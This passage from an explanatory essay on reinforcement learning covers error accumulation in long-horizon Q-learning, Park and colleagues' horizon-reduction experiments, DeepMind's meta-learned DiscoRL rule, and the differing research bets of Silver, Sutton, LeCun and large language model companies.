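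The one-bit limit applies only to agents that learn from nothing except pass or fail. Partial credit provides more information, though perhaps only a few useful bits. An agent can also learn from its observations, as DreamerV3 does. A program that fails a test usually produces an error message, which contains far more than one bit about what went wrong. A better learning rule might therefore learn much more from the same attempt, without any change to the interface.

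### Errors that grow over long tasks

Q-learning avoids part of this problem because it can learn from every step and, as an off-policy method, reuse old experience many times. PPO and GRPO are on-policy, meaning they need fresh attempts by the current agent. That is practical for a language model but not for most robots. In *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025), Seohong Park estimates that a robot would need more than several months to gather as many samples as companies use for reward learning on a language model. Someone would have to be there day and night to reset it. An off-policy method, by contrast, has taught a robot dog to walk in 20 minutes.

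But Park thinks current Q-learning doesn't work well on tasks that take more than about 100 meaningful decisions. Each target relies on the network's own estimate of the next situation's value, so errors pass from one estimate to the one before it and accumulate over a long task.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with a simulated combination lock. The lock has a row of positions, each with two possible actions. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the end. With 512 positions, the first position has a value of about −510. A wrong choice there adds only one step, so the agent has to distinguish two values near −510 that differ by 1.

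If each update adds an error of 0.01, the errors total about 5 over the length of the lock, which could easily hide that difference. With multi-step learning, as in Rainbow, and 64 steps per target, the value passes back through only eight updates, so the errors total 0.08.

As the locks grew from 256 to 4,096 positions, ordinary DQN got worse faster than the 64-step version did. Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN's estimates were much further from the true values. A larger network, a smaller learning rate or a slower target network helped little or not at all.

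They then tested standard methods on four difficult simulated robot tasks: moving eight cubes, solving two puzzles by pressing buttons, and getting a humanoid through a giant maze. The agents learned from recordings of up to a billion steps, 1,000 times as many as usual, so they didn't have to explore. They also received the simulator's exact state, so they didn't have to learn to interpret images. None of the standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with the eight cubes. One method still couldn't master the tasks with a network of 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train.

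Shortening the chain of estimates helped more than any other change. Adding multi-step targets to one method, with the same network and data, greatly improved its results on many of the tasks. A new method called SHARSA also uses two policies. One proposes intermediate goals, a value estimate picks the best of them, and the other policy tries to reach it. SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, though neither mastered all four.

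This is good evidence that the learning rule can be the obstacle, because the designers had already removed most of the difficulty of perception and exploration. It doesn't show that perception is easy, and SHARSA's intermediate goals partly change the options the agent chooses from. Companies that train language models get around the problem with policy gradients, which require fresh attempts but don't build long chains of estimates. AlphaZero likewise learned from finished games. But when only the final result is scored, it is hard to tell which of thousands of steps mattered.

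A follow-up, *RL without TD learning* (Park, 2025), describes a method based on "divide and conquer". The method estimates the distance to a goal by combining the distance to a halfway point with the distance from there to the goal. Halving a journey of 1,024 steps down to single steps takes ten levels, whereas one-step Q-learning needs over a thousand updates in a row. Park says the method scales well to long tasks. The halving works because the tasks are about reaching a goal, and it is less obvious how to split a task such as keeping a customer satisfied.

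### A learning rule found by a machine

People designed all of these rules, but a machine can also search for one. In "Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms" (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe DiscoRL, a system that does this.

The designer of a learning rule normally decides what the agent should predict, such as the return, and how to calculate the target for that prediction. DiscoRL leaves much of this open. Its agent produces a policy, some ordinary predictions, and two lists of numbers with no meaning assigned in advance. The learning rule is a second network, the meta-network, which takes the agent's outputs and rewards over a stretch of play and produces a target for each output. The agent then adjusts its parameters to bring its outputs closer to those targets.

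During training, many agents learn different games using the current meta-network. The system then calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the rewards the agents later earned, and adjusts it to increase those rewards. After this training, the meta-network stays fixed, and new agents can use it to learn from scratch. The meta-network uses the agents' outputs, not the screen, so the same learning rule can train agents with different observations and actions.

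The researchers discovered one rule, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games. Agents that used it reached an average normalized score of 1,386% on those games, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This beat MuZero and the other published rules in the comparison. But the researchers had used the same games to find the rule, so the results on unfamiliar ones are more informative. On Procgen, which was not used in the search, Disco57 also beat the published methods. In NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game, it would have come third in a 2021 competition with more than 40 teams. A second rule, discovered on 103 environments, did better on several of the other tests.

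DiscoRL shows that learning rules matter and that people don't have to write every part of them. A better rule raised scores on games it had not been designed for, without a better interface. People still chose the general form of the rule, the ordinary predictions, the search method and the games. The meta-network is a trained neural network rather than a line of mathematics, which suggests that the best rule need not be short. The code that searches for it may still be fairly short, as Sutton recommends in "The Bitter Lesson".

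The result also makes it harder to separate the rule from its environment, because the more varied set of games produced a more widely useful rule. None of the games required an agent to learn for years or deal with the real world, so DiscoRL hasn't shown that a search can find a rule that overcomes loss of plasticity or one that suits robots.

### Who is betting on what

By late 2026, several companies had made different bets on where better learning will come from.

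| Company | Main source of learning | What it wants to change |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | An agent's own trial and error | Replace reliance on human data with large-scale reinforcement learning |
| Oak Lab (Sutton and Javed) | A single continuous stream of experience | The learning rule itself, so that learning never stops |
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | Prediction of what will happen in the world | What the network learns to predict, with reward in a minor role |
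| The large language model companies | Human text first, then reward | Mainly the amount of computation and the number of tasks |

Silver's company is worth $5 billion, according to Kahn. Its six new cofounders include Oh, who led the work on DiscoRL, and Lasse Espeholt, who led the work on IMPALA. Silver is also buying a great deal of computation, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes the company as an "anti-LLM" developer that wants to build "superlearners". The company is a practical test of the ideas in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", but its plans and investment aren't yet evidence that those ideas work.

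Sutton and Javed expect their approach to do worse than existing systems before it does better. They want to start with a small team and train networks from scratch, because a network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else. They eventually want to build a trillion-parameter agent that runs on 20 watts, which Javed says is impossible with today's memory chips but could become possible in five to ten years. Sutton's disagreement with the rest of the industry is smaller than it may appear. He calls language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and estimates that they represent a fifth to a quarter of intelligence. He doesn't object to prior knowledge, as long as the agent can keep adding to it.

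LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs. "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022) had already described his proposal for an agent that learns a model of the world mainly by watching and uses it to plan. The model predicts a summary of what will happen next, without unpredictable details such as how each leaf on a tree will move. This design follows from his cake comparison, since watching provides far more information than reward does. It also depends on better learning, though more on learning to predict than on learning from reward.

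The large language model companies have mostly scaled up the methods they already have. In a passage quoted in the Oxford essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes training models to reason with reinforcement learning as "a new focus of scaling" in 2024. The companies have also kept improving their algorithms. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian summary of an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, reports his estimate that training algorithms became three to six times more efficient each year over the past decade, while the computation available per dollar grew only about 1.5 times a year. Over ten years, those rates would multiply efficiency by at least 59,000 and computation per dollar by about 58. The efficiency gains can come from better network designs as well as better learning rules.

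In a November 2026 article, Genewein lists continual learning and building models of the world among the remaining weaknesses of current systems. According to the article, researchers haven't agreed whether extending existing designs will be enough to fix them or whether AI needs fundamentally new approaches.
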